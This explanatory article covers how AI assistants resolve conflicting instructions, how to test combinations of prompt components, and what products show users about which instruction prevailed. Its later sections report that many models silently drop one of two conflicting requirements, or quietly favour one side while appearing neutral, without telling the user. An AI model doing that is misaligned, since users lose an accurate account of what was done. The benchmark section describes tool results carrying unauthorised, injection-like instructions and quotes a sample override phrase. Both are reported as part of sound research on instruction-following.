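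According to the AGENTS.md website, the instruction file closest to the one being edited takes precedence, and an explicit request in the chat overrides every file. In Codex, the result depends partly on where the user starts the program. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex collects instruction files once per run, from the top of the repository down to the folder where it starts. If a programmer starts it at the top and then edits code in a payments folder, Codex won't automatically load that folder's rules. Claude Code, by contrast, loads a subfolder's instructions when it opens a file there.

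Codex joins the instruction files with the nearest one last. According to OpenAI's documentation, nearer files override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". But Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, so it may leave out the nearest file, which is supposed to prevail.

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a file named AGENTS.override.md to a folder. Codex reads it instead of that folder's AGENTS.md, so the model never receives the replaced text. Developers can also state that one instruction replaces another. In OpenAI's example, the payments team's file specifies one test command "instead of" another, which makes clear that the team knew about the general rule and meant to replace it.

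### One question, two languages

Suppose a company wants all replies in Spanish, but a programmer prefers Portuguese. GitHub uses both languages in its examples of custom instructions. The programmer asks why the login fails, without mentioning a language. The table compares Copilot on GitHub's website with an assistant the company has built on an OpenAI model. The company's assistant receives the programmer's saved preference as a user message.

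| | GitHub Copilot | Company assistant under the chain of command |
|---|---|---|
| "Always respond in Spanish" | Organization instruction, lowest priority | Developer message |
| "Always respond in Portuguese" | Personal instruction, highest priority | User message |
| Language of the reply | Portuguese | Spanish |

The programmer would get the same explanation in different languages, and each product would have followed its own rule. The chain of command leaves some room for interpretation. If the company's prompt made clear that Spanish was meant for customers, a Portuguese reply to an employee might serve the prompt's purpose just as well.

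If Claude Code's company-wide and personal instruction files contained the same two sentences, it could reply in either language. Typing "in Portuguese, please" into the chat would decide the language under the AGENTS.md rule, but not in the company's assistant, where a typed request is still a user message.

### The clinic scheduler

Ranking instructions by author can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same author. For example, Anthropic wrote both of Claude Code's instructions about the to-do tool, and xAI wrote both Grok's advice on tone and its commitment to neutrality.

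OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 gives a clear example of conflicting instructions in a prompt for an assistant that schedules clinic appointments. One instruction forbids the assistant to book an appointment without the patient's explicit consent recorded in the chart. Another tells it to give urgent patients the earliest same-day slot without contacting them, to reduce risk.

Suppose a patient with a worsening infection needs to be seen today, and the chart has no record of consent. Under the chain of command:

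1. Both instructions apply to the case.
2. Both are at the developer level, so neither outranks the other.
3. Both are in the same message, so the rule about later messages doesn't help.
4. The model is left with two valid instructions and can't follow both.

The author's purpose doesn't clearly settle the conflict either, because the consent rule protects the patient's right to decide and the urgent rule protects the patient's health.

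OpenAI repaired the prompt by having the assistant assign the urgent slot after informing the patient. This removes the instruction not to contact the patient, but informing a patient isn't the same as recording their consent, so a strict reader could still find a conflict. Having the assistant hold the slot while it asks for consent would be a stricter repair.

The prompt also told the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but to tell the patient to call 911 immediately in an emergency. OpenAI fixed this second contradiction by adding an exception that skips the lookup in an emergency. Both repairs depend on what the clinic wants, which the assistant can't work out from who wrote the instructions.

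According to the guide, contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models because it follows instructions closely. It uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the conflicting instructions instead of picking one at random. Anthropic's Shihipar later described much the same extra effort in Claude. A model that picked one at random would answer faster, but it might book the appointment without consent.

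### Tests of conflicts between levels

Two benchmarks from 2025 suggested that models followed such rankings poorly. IHEval tested conflicts among system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool results, and the best open-source model resolved 48% of them correctly. *Control Illusion* set system instructions against user instructions, mostly on formatting, and GPT-4o obeyed the instruction with priority 63.8% of the time, even when the prompt emphasised it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites both scores.

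*Control Illusion* also found that wording such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than the system role did. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that models obey system instructions weakly but comply strongly with signs of authority or expertise. An instruction file that mentions the head of security might therefore influence a model more than the file's formal rank suggests.

Newer models do considerably better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 2,323 conflict scenarios on 32 model configurations, five times each. In 499 scenarios, a user's request conflicted with the system prompt; for example, the system prompt forbade the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples". In the other 1,824, a tool's result contained an instruction the user hadn't authorised.

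| Model | Followed the system prompt over the user | Followed the user over a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On similar tasks without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, so the conflict caused most failures, not the difficulty of the task. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the two at the top of the table.

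The average for system prompts covers large differences between rules. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%. On one set of requests, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the prompt also prescribed the exact wording of a refusal, the score fell to 85.0%. McCauley and colleagues point out that, to pass, the model then had to both follow the rule and give that refusal, so the lower score doesn't show that it broke the original rule more often.

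The tool conflicts in the benchmark are closer to prompt injection than to a disagreement between legitimate authors. The results also don't cover tool descriptions such as the one that requires version 3, because the benchmark placed its conflicting instructions in tool outputs.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the type of message made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity indicated beforehand which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. A model can therefore represent the conflict internally and still follow the lower-ranked instruction, though this experiment covered only four conflicts in one model.

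Models that grade other models' answers can make the same mistake. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that when the system prompt and the user disagreed, these judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user. On examples from IHEval, most did significantly worse than random guessing. A company that tested its precedence rules with such a judge could therefore approve the wrong behaviour. McCauley and colleagues gave their judges detailed rubrics and checked 300 of the verdicts against human ones, and all 300 matched.

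### Tests of conflicts within one level

A system prompt normally comes first, has its own role and reads like a policy. When a model ignores it, most benchmarks can't show which of these features mattered. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the instructions' wording fixed and varied their position, role and the label naming their source. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models and scored them with a program instead of a judge model.

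In one trial, five sources each required a different style for the names in a data file:

| Source | Required style |
|---|---|
| Company that runs the agent, in the system message | camelCase |
| Repository configuration, in the system message | PascalCase |
| User | kebab-case |
| Tool result | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE |
| Saved memory | snake_case |

Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. A ranking by role would have ruled out the styles from the tool result, the user and the saved memory, but it couldn't have chosen between the first two styles, because both were in the system message.

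Order largely decided which of two conflicting instructions a model followed. When both were in the same message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. Inside the system message, they followed the second at most 36% of the time. These percentages exclude replies that followed neither instruction. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Qwen 3 models favoured the later message, as OpenAI's rule for equal ranks would require, while OpenAI's own gpt-oss models were nearly even.

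If Codex's harness puts the combined instruction files in a single message, a model that behaved like those in the study would tend to follow the general file at the beginning rather than the specific one at the end. The study included gpt-oss but not the models that normally run Codex, and words such as "instead of" might change the result. Even so, placing an instruction later in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will prevail.

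Instructions in the system message prevailed less often than the role's rank suggests. When a company policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, Qwen models usually did not follow the policy, whereas gpt-oss usually did when it gave a usable answer. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labelled user message at the start of the conversation, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

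Laddha and colleagues also tried giving each instruction a priority number and telling the model that the lowest number wins. An author could use these numbers to rank two of their own fragments, which a hierarchy of roles can't do. Qwen models followed the numbers better when they reasoned before answering, and Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 66% to 88%. But none of the 14 models followed even a two-level ranking in as many as 95% of its usable replies.

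## Testing combinations of components before release

Models don't always follow precedence rules, so a developer has to run the assembled prompt to find out which of two fragments will prevail. But there are usually too many possible prompts to run them all. Twenty on-off switches, one for each optional piece of Claude Code's leaked prompt, allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each combination once would take 12 days at one second per request. The same switches form only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and a single prompt tests many of them.

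### Every pair in a few assemblies

A pairwise test suite is a set of configurations in which every pair of switches has all four combinations of settings at least once: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Four switches have 16 combinations, but five assemblies are enough to cover the pairs:

| Assembly | Memory | Code repository | Custom output style | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
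| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

For example, memory and the output style are both off in assembly 1 and both on in assemblies 3 and 5. Assembly 2 has the style on and memory off, and assembly 4 has the reverse. The other five pairs also appear in all four on/off combinations.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the size of the smallest such suite. For k switches, the suite needs n assemblies, where n is the smallest number for which C(n − 1, n/2) is at least k. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and n/2 is rounded up. Since C(5, 3) = 10, six assemblies cover up to 10 switches. Seven cover up to 15 and eight cover up to 35, so eight are enough for Claude Code's twenty switches.

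The suite for 10 switches is easy to build. The first assembly has every switch off. Each switch is then on in three of the other five assemblies, with a different set of three for each switch. There are exactly ten such sets. Any two of them overlap, so every pair of switches is on together in at least one assembly. The sets also differ, so each switch in a pair is on in at least one assembly where the other is off.

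Covering larger groups of switches takes more assemblies. Ten switches have 1,024 possible assemblies, of which 12 are enough to cover every group of three switches and 24 are enough to cover every group of four.

A suite like this is good at finding frequent failures. If an assembly fails one run in ten, 29 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Running each of the eight assemblies 29 times takes 232 runs for each kind of request.

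*M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the guarantee depends on how the tester defines the switches. If a tester treats output style as either on or off, the suite tests only the style the tester chose and would miss a conflict with a style that a user wrote.

### How many conditions a fault needs

Studies of ordinary software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others support testing small groups of components together. A fault may occur only when several conditions are true at once. In NIST's example, a program fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so testing either condition alone would not reveal the fault.

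*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the percentages for the NASA system.

| Software | Faults that needed at most two conditions | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 recalls with enough detail) | 97% | 4 |
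| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Over 70% | 6 |
| NASA data system (329 reports) | 93% | No more than 6 |

Testing only pairs gave less consistent results elsewhere. In software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80% of two kinds of planning fault but only about half of the engine and interface faults. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering groups of four to six conditions for very strong assurance.

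These figures may not carry over to prompts. In an ordinary program, a fault often depends on a few conditions in the code, and most other settings don't affect it. A language model processes the whole prompt, so any fragment might affect the answer a little. Even neutral filler had an effect in Mason's experiment. An agent may also fail because its prompt is too long, rather than because of any particular pair of fragments.

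Testing combinations may also be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, according to the 2004 study. A pairwise suite records which fragments are present but not their order, and order had a large effect in the tests by Laddha and colleagues.

The user's request is also a condition. Claude Code's contradictory instructions about the to-do tool matter only when both are present and the user asks for a commit, so the fault has three conditions. A tester who tried every pair of Grok's instructions only on friendly threads could have missed the problem. The test suite therefore needs to vary the type of request as well as the switches.

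### An interaction measured in pass rates

Under the telephone engineers' definition of an interaction, a feature either satisfies its property or doesn't. A model may satisfy a property in one run and violate it in the next, but the definition can still work with a pass rate, the share of runs that satisfy the property, in place of a yes-or-no answer.

Let f be the pass rate on one property. A developer measures it with neither fragment, with only A, with only B, and with both. The interaction is then:

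I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

This is the effect of adding A when B is present, minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero. These invented pass rates, in percent, show three possibilities:

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate costs | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 0 |
| A conflict | 90 | 90 | 90 | 70 | −20 |
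| Two copies of one safeguard | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 | −15 |

When each fragment does the same harm with or without the other, the combined prompt is the worst of the four prompts, but there is no interaction. In a conflict, each fragment is harmless until the other is present. Two copies of a safeguard have a negative interaction without conflicting, because the second copy has nothing left to improve.

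A developer therefore needs the interaction and all four pass rates to decide what to do. With the invented scores used earlier to explain Anthropic's April word limits, the interaction is 0 if the limits were harmful by themselves and −3 if they were harmful only in combination.

The developer also has to repeat the comparison for each fragment's property. With the conflicting rules for commit messages, a model that always adds the credit line would score perfectly on one property and zero on the other.

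### How many runs a three-point change takes

Small interactions are expensive to measure. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks, N, needed to detect a difference:

N = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and σ² is the variance of that difference on a single task. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

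Suppose adding a fragment lowers the pass rate from 80% to 77%. If each version of the prompt is tested on a different set of tasks, their variances add up to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337. Detecting the drop then takes 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.03², or about 2,940 tasks per version.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because the difficulty the versions share cancels out. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the variance falls to 0.169 and the number of tasks to about 1,470. Kotawala found a similar reduction, by a median factor of 2.15, in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard.

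An interaction has four pass rates, each with its own random error. The estimates below assume that the pass rate is 80% in three versions and 77% with both fragments:

| To detect | Versions | Total runs, different tasks | Total runs, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-point drop | 2 | 5,880 | 2,940 |
| A three-point interaction | 4 | 22,900 | 11,500 |

Detecting the interaction takes nearly four times as many runs as detecting the drop. Many evaluations are far too small to detect either. With the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, each run once per version, a developer could reliably detect only a drop of about 6.6 points or more.

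Testing all 190 pairs this way would take 211 versions of the prompt (one with no optional fragments, 20 with one and 190 with two) and about 600,000 runs. Even if no pair interacted, a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test would produce about nine or ten false alarms. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would require about 2.6 times as many tasks. A developer could first use static checks of the prompt's text to reduce the number of pairs to test.

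Setting all twenty switches at random for every run requires far fewer runs than testing each pair separately. For any given pair, about a quarter of the runs then have each combination of settings, so the same 22,900 runs provide an estimate for all 190 pairs. But each estimate is an average over the other 18 switches, so if two fragments conflict only when a third is present, the conflict will look weaker than it is.

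Repeating each task also reduces the error, up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which running each question twice reduces the variance by a third and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs could not reduce the variance in that example by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between runs was typically larger than variation due to the choice of questions, so repetition is often worthwhile.

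Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to reduce the variation, because this changes the behaviour under test. Miller also found that the true margin of error on one reading test was about three times the usual estimate because many questions concerned the same passage. Coding tasks from a single repository could have the same effect, in which case the estimates in the table would be too low.

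### All 32 combinations of five components

With only five components, a researcher can test every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five blocks of prompt text for a simple agent:

- Planning tells the model to plan its search before each action.
- Tool use explains how to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer.
- Memory tells it to keep track of the facts it has found.
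- Structured reasoning tells it to set out the evidence and the gaps at each step.
- Reflection tells it to consider after each result whether to search differently.

The main test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require several facts to answer. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of the answer match the correct one. Liu ran all 32 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and repeated 16 of them with ten random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a run). These are some of the ten-seed averages:

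| Components | Score |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.233 |
| Tool use and structured reasoning | 0.215 |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.193 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 |
| All five | 0.177 |

With tool use always on, the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is:

0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = +0.045

Structured reasoning alone lowered the score by 0.018, and reflection alone lowered it by 0.040. If these losses had added up, the agent with both would have scored 0.175. It scored 0.220, so each component did less harm when the other was present. The interaction is positive, but the agent still scored slightly higher with neither component.

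The estimate is uncertain. If the four averages vary independently, its 95% range runs from just above zero to about 0.09. The seed that Liu used for the full set of combinations gives a much larger interaction, +0.126. On Llama 3.1 70B, the interaction is −0.022, also from one seed.

Liu mainly compares the best combination with the agent that has all five components. On the 8B model, tool use alone scored 32% higher than the full agent (p = 0.023), but the full agent's score was low and the absolute difference was 0.056. On the 70B model, the gap was 19%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

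On Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared, with tool use alone scoring 0.396 and the full agent 0.398. Liu suggests that more capable models tolerate unnecessary components better, but the Haiku test used only one seed and eight combinations. A similar score on factual questions doesn't rule out interactions that affect how well the model follows instructions. Mason found large effects of that kind in the same model.

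The best combination of components depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B model solved 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, but only 22% with tool use alone and 24% with all five components.

### Prediction without interaction terms

Liu also tested whether the separate effects of the components were enough to predict the 32 scores on HotpotQA. The simpler statistical model has a starting value and one number for each component, which is added if the component is present. The larger model has ten more numbers, one for each pair of components.

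The larger model explained 93.7% of the variation in the existing scores, compared with 91.6% for the simpler one. But when Liu left out one combination at a time and predicted its score from the other 31, the simpler model explained 87.2% and the larger one only 74.8%. The larger model had partly fitted random noise because it had to estimate 16 numbers from 32 scores. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently.

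That conclusion goes too far, because most of the simpler model's success comes from a single component. Tool use accounts for about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores, partly because the tool-use block explains how to submit an answer. No agent without that block scored above 0.099.

Among the 16 combinations that include tool use, however, the separate effects of the other four components account for about 37% of the variation in scores, and the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection accounts for another 26%. These percentages are rough because the scores come from one seed. Still, a developer who has already decided to include tools would have good reason to test structured reasoning and reflection together.

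In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two open-weight models to complete "3+2=" after 8,192 different prompts. Each prompt could include one of seven instructions and any combination of ten worked examples, half of them wrong. They scored each prompt by the probability of the answer "5" relative to its probability without any added text.

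Models of the separate effects explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding interactions among the examples raised this to 78–86%. The 72–77% fit that Lauziere and colleagues report came from the models without interactions, although Liu attributes it to a pairwise model.

Wrong examples usually lowered the score, but two together often did less harm than their separate effects would suggest. The effects of instructions were harder to predict. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score about as much as "Ignore what I say next" did. Lauziere and colleagues did not test interactions between instructions or predict results for prompts their model had not been fitted to, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Liu's 87.2%.

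### Gains that disappear together

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested components closer to those of a working prompt. They combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency into 27 prompts, and ran them on 164 programming problems with five models that OpenAI has since replaced.

GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. From the separate effects of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency, Jadhav and colleagues predicted that it would solve 85.4% with all three together. It solved 73.2%, which was 12.2 points below the prediction and only one problem fewer than with the plain prompt. A developer who tested each addition separately would have wrongly expected a large improvement from combining them.

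All eight combinations of three additions did worse than predicted on GPT-4o-mini, but these results aren't independent, because each prediction subtracts the plain prompt's score twice. If that score happened to be two points too low, every interaction would look four points too negative. The two GPT-4.1 models had average interactions of +1.7 and +1.3 points, so the problem didn't occur in every model.

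### Adding extensions one at a time

Microsoft recommends a simpler procedure for developers who use several extensions. The developers first measure the agent's performance without extensions, then add one at a time and measure again after each. If extension C makes the results worse, they test C alone and with each of the others to find out whether it conflicts with one of them or the agent has too many extensions.

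With three extensions, the developer first adds them one at a time, testing none, A, A and B, and all three, and then tests C alone, A and C, and B and C. These tests cover every combination except B alone. With 15 extensions, adding them one at a time takes 16 measurements, while testing every combination would take 32,768.

The procedure can miss a conflict if the new extension helps overall. Suppose C raises the score by eight points but its conflict with A lowers it by five. The score still rises by three, so the developer sees no reason to investigate. The order in which extensions are added can also change whether one appears to help. In Liu's single-seed scores, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to a combination of planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

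Adding one component at a time would have found the best combination on GSM8K. In Liu's results, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% with reflection and then to 43% with structured reasoning. Liu argues that the procedure would fail because every addition to tool use made the results worse, but this is inconsistent with those scores.

Microsoft's overall measure is net lift, the result with all extensions minus the result with none. In its example, which uses illustrative percentages, extension A alone adds 15% and extension B alone adds 12%, so the two would add 27% if their gains added up. If together they add only 10%, less than A adds alone, the developer should keep A and remove B.

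In Microsoft's other example, the two components add 15% and 12% alone and 20% together. The interaction is 20 − 15 − 12 = −7, so each reduces the other's benefit, although Microsoft says that they reinforce each other. Having both is still worthwhile because 20% is more than either adds alone. Net lift can show whether the whole set is worth having, but not whether a smaller set would be better.

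### What removing one line can miss

Single-line ablation instead starts from the complete prompt and removes a single line. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the result applies only to the configuration tested. A line that makes no difference under the default settings may matter when a user turns on a custom output style.

Duplicate safeguards are especially easy to misjudge because each one looks unnecessary when tested separately. In the invented example above, the pass rate is 95% with both copies and stays at 95% when either one is removed, but it falls to 80% when both are removed. Before deleting several lines that each seem unnecessary, a developer should therefore test the prompt with all of them removed.

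Removing an instruction also shortens the prompt, which can itself change the model's behaviour. Replacing the instruction with neutral text of the same length would help separate the two effects, although the neutral text could also affect behaviour. Liu tried a similar control for whole components. The padded agents scored only about 0.03, as low as agents without tools, so the padding had probably replaced the tool instructions too. A better control would have kept the tool instructions and replaced only the rest.

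A fractional design is a compromise between removing one component and testing every combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes one that tests four components with eight of the 16 combinations. These eight cover every on/off combination of the first three components, and the fourth is on whenever an odd number of the others are on. This separates each component's own effect from the interactions between pairs. But the interaction between the first and second components cannot be distinguished from the one between the third and fourth, so a developer who finds an effect there has to run more combinations to learn which pair is responsible.

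## Showing users which instruction prevailed

Even a well-tested assistant will still have some conflicts when it reaches users, who then have to work out what happened from the results. Telephone subscribers had the same difficulty. In one of Zave's examples, a family that needs to change its travel plans sets up a conference call and adds its travel company, whose automated line expects callers to press keys. The conference feature uses keypad tones for its own commands, such as muting a line, so the tones never reach the travel company's system. Zave adds that the family probably has no idea what is wrong.

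In another example, Carol is talking to Bob and uses three-way calling to add Alice. She expects to hear ringing or a busy signal, but some feature or piece of equipment discards that signal as an error because it arrives after a conversation has started or seems to be travelling in the wrong direction. Carol hears nothing, decides that three-way calling doesn't work and gives up, although Alice's telephone may have been ringing.

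The family and Carol at least know that something has gone wrong, but an assistant's user may not, because the assistant normally gives a reply that looks complete.

### Models that can find a conflict but don't mention it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find conflicts in a user's request and whether they tell the user. The researchers wrote 100 simple requests, such as asking a software developer for a product demonstration by email. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, added requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote others that contradicted them. The email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results and rewrote any debatable conflict, such as "150–200 words" against "brief".

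This produced 864 requests with one conflict each. The researchers mixed them with the 100 original requests, which had none, and asked 18 models whether each request contained a conflict. They scored the answers using F1, which combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%, showing almost no ability to distinguish requests with conflicts from those without, since a model that always reported a conflict would have averaged about 66%.

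A model can also score high despite raising false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 88.5% on several types of conflict. A model would get that score if it found all 100 conflicts but also wrongly reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 requests that had none.

He and colleagues then gave six models the conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. With one or two conflicts in a request, GPT-4o wrote the email or story in 97.5% of cases without mentioning that it had dropped a requirement. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, but still in only 45% of cases. In 36% it asked the user what to do, and in 9% it chose a solution itself and told the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 64% of replies when there were five or six, but in only 32% when there were one or two, which is when users are most likely to overlook them.

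The users in this test could have found the contradiction by rereading their own message, which contained both requirements. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, put the conflict in the system prompt, where a user normally can't see it. They gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and then asked for help with ordinary matters, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses.

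| What the model wrote | When asked if the roles were compatible | When answering an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| The roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| There is some tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| No mention of a conflict | 4% | 50% |

The direct question prompts a model to look for tension, and some of the pairs, such as helpful and cautious, are not strict opposites. The 96% that found some conflict may therefore include cases where there was nothing to disclose in an ordinary answer. But in 45% of their replies to the combined roles, the models followed one role and dropped the other. Even among replies classed as compromises, 35% leaned towards one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. A user could easily mistake such an answer for a neutral one.

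In tests by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed warnings worded in other ways. Some tasks, such as producing a data file in a fixed format, also left little room for a warning.

When an agent doesn't show which instruction prevailed, users can't infer it from a simple rule about order. He et al. found that models tended to follow the later of two conflicting requirements, whereas Laddha et al., using different models and tasks, found a strong preference for the earlier one when both were in the same message. Neither study, nor the one by Lee et al., tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may more often disclose which instruction they followed.

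### What current products display

A product can show which instructions it loaded, which of them conflicted, or which one prevailed. Most displays cover only the first.

In Claude Code, the `/context` command lists everything in the model's input by category, including the system prompt, tools, memory files, skills and messages. Anthropic recommends running it first when the model ignores an instruction, because the usual cause is that a file didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place or was overridden by another file. According to Anthropic's documentation, other commands give more detail on one category: `/memory` shows where the memory files are and can open them, `/skills` lists the skills from the project, the user and plugins, and `/mcp` shows which servers are connected. The `/skills` list omits the skills that come with the program, which `/context` includes.

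Suppose a programmer's personal file contains an instruction to write detailed comments in the login code, and the team's file contains an instruction to write none. `/context` would show that both files had loaded, but the programmer would still have to open them, find the two instructions and guess which one the model had followed. If one of the instructions were in Anthropic's system prompt instead, the programmer could see only that a system prompt was present.

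`/permissions` shows the allow and deny rules in effect after the program has combined all the settings. The program can list these rules because it enforces them itself. It can't produce a similar list for instruction files because the model treats them as "context, not enforced configuration", in Anthropic's words.

`/doctor` checks the whole setup and reports invalid settings files, unused extensions and duplicate helper agents. Anthropic also recommends it for trimming skills and project files. These checks can remove some causes of conflict before a task begins, but they can't show which of two valid instructions the model followed in a particular reply.

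GitHub Copilot's chat lists a repository's instruction file among a reply's references if it used the file. This is convenient because users can see it next to the reply without knowing a command. However, the reference is to the whole file, so it doesn't show whether the model followed nine of the rules and dropped the tenth.

ChatGPT has a similar display for personal information. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes a January 2026 release note, which states that any past chat used to answer a question appears as a source. According to OpenAI's help page, "Sources" may appear below a personalised reply and can now also include a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. If ChatGPT recommends a vegetarian restaurant because of a two-year-old memory, the user can find the memory and correct it.

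However, VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the display showed only some of the context behind a response. It warned that companies could end up with a second record that didn't match their own logs. A user who finds no relevant memory in the list can't conclude that no memory influenced the response. The list also doesn't show when the model considered a custom instruction but followed something else.

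Some companies publish their system prompts, so outsiders can look for contradictions that the products wouldn't show them. But a published prompt may differ from what a particular user's model received, as with the line missing from xAI's public Grok files.

| Display | What loaded | What conflicted | What prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/context` | Yes, by category | No | No |
| Claude Code, `/permissions` | Permission rules | No | Yes, for permission rules |
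| Claude Code, `/doctor` | Partly | Duplicates and invalid settings | No |
| Copilot's references | Instruction files used | No | No |
| ChatGPT's Sources | Some personal context | No | No |
| Published system prompts | The public text only | Only if a reader notices | No |

### Predicting what a smart home will do

Researchers have studied how well people understand interacting instructions in home automation. Many smart homes run on rules that users write themselves, such as "if it starts raining, turn the lights blue". The rules are short and a program follows them exactly, so their effects ought to be much easier to predict than a language model's behavior.

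Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* describes a study, conducted with Zave, of a smart lock that had four features. Some features locked the door for security, others unlocked it for convenience, and three rules settled conflicts between them. Participants had the rules in front of them as they answered 15 questions about the state of the door. In one, a driver comes home with a car full of groceries and is still carrying them in five minutes later, and 87% of participants were wrong about whether the door was locked. The best score was a lawyer's, and no participant answered all 15 questions correctly.

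People tended to expect the lock to err on the side of keeping the door locked. Yarosh concludes that rules that are simple for a computer may take people more effort to understand. Publishing a precedence rule is therefore not enough to let users predict its results, even if the system follows it perfectly.

Faulty rules are even harder to predict. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), 153 people predicted the behaviour of ready-made rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of fault. Most kinds of fault made correct predictions less likely.

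### A warning and a step-by-step explanation

Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, tested two ways of helping people who have written conflicting rules. Their program, EUDebug, highlights and briefly describes any problem it finds as soon as the user finishes a rule. The user can then ask for a simulation that goes through the rules one at a time.

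Fifteen students with no programming experience entered 12 rules that produced five problems. Three of the rules were:

1. If I leave work, lock the office door.
2. If the office door is locked, arm the camera.
3. If the camera is armed, unlock the office door.

Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the office unlocked whenever the owner goes home. After seeing the warning, all 15 participants correctly rejected the last rule. Four of them gave the wrong reason because they had considered only that rule and not the chain leading to it, so they might later have rewritten the wrong rule.

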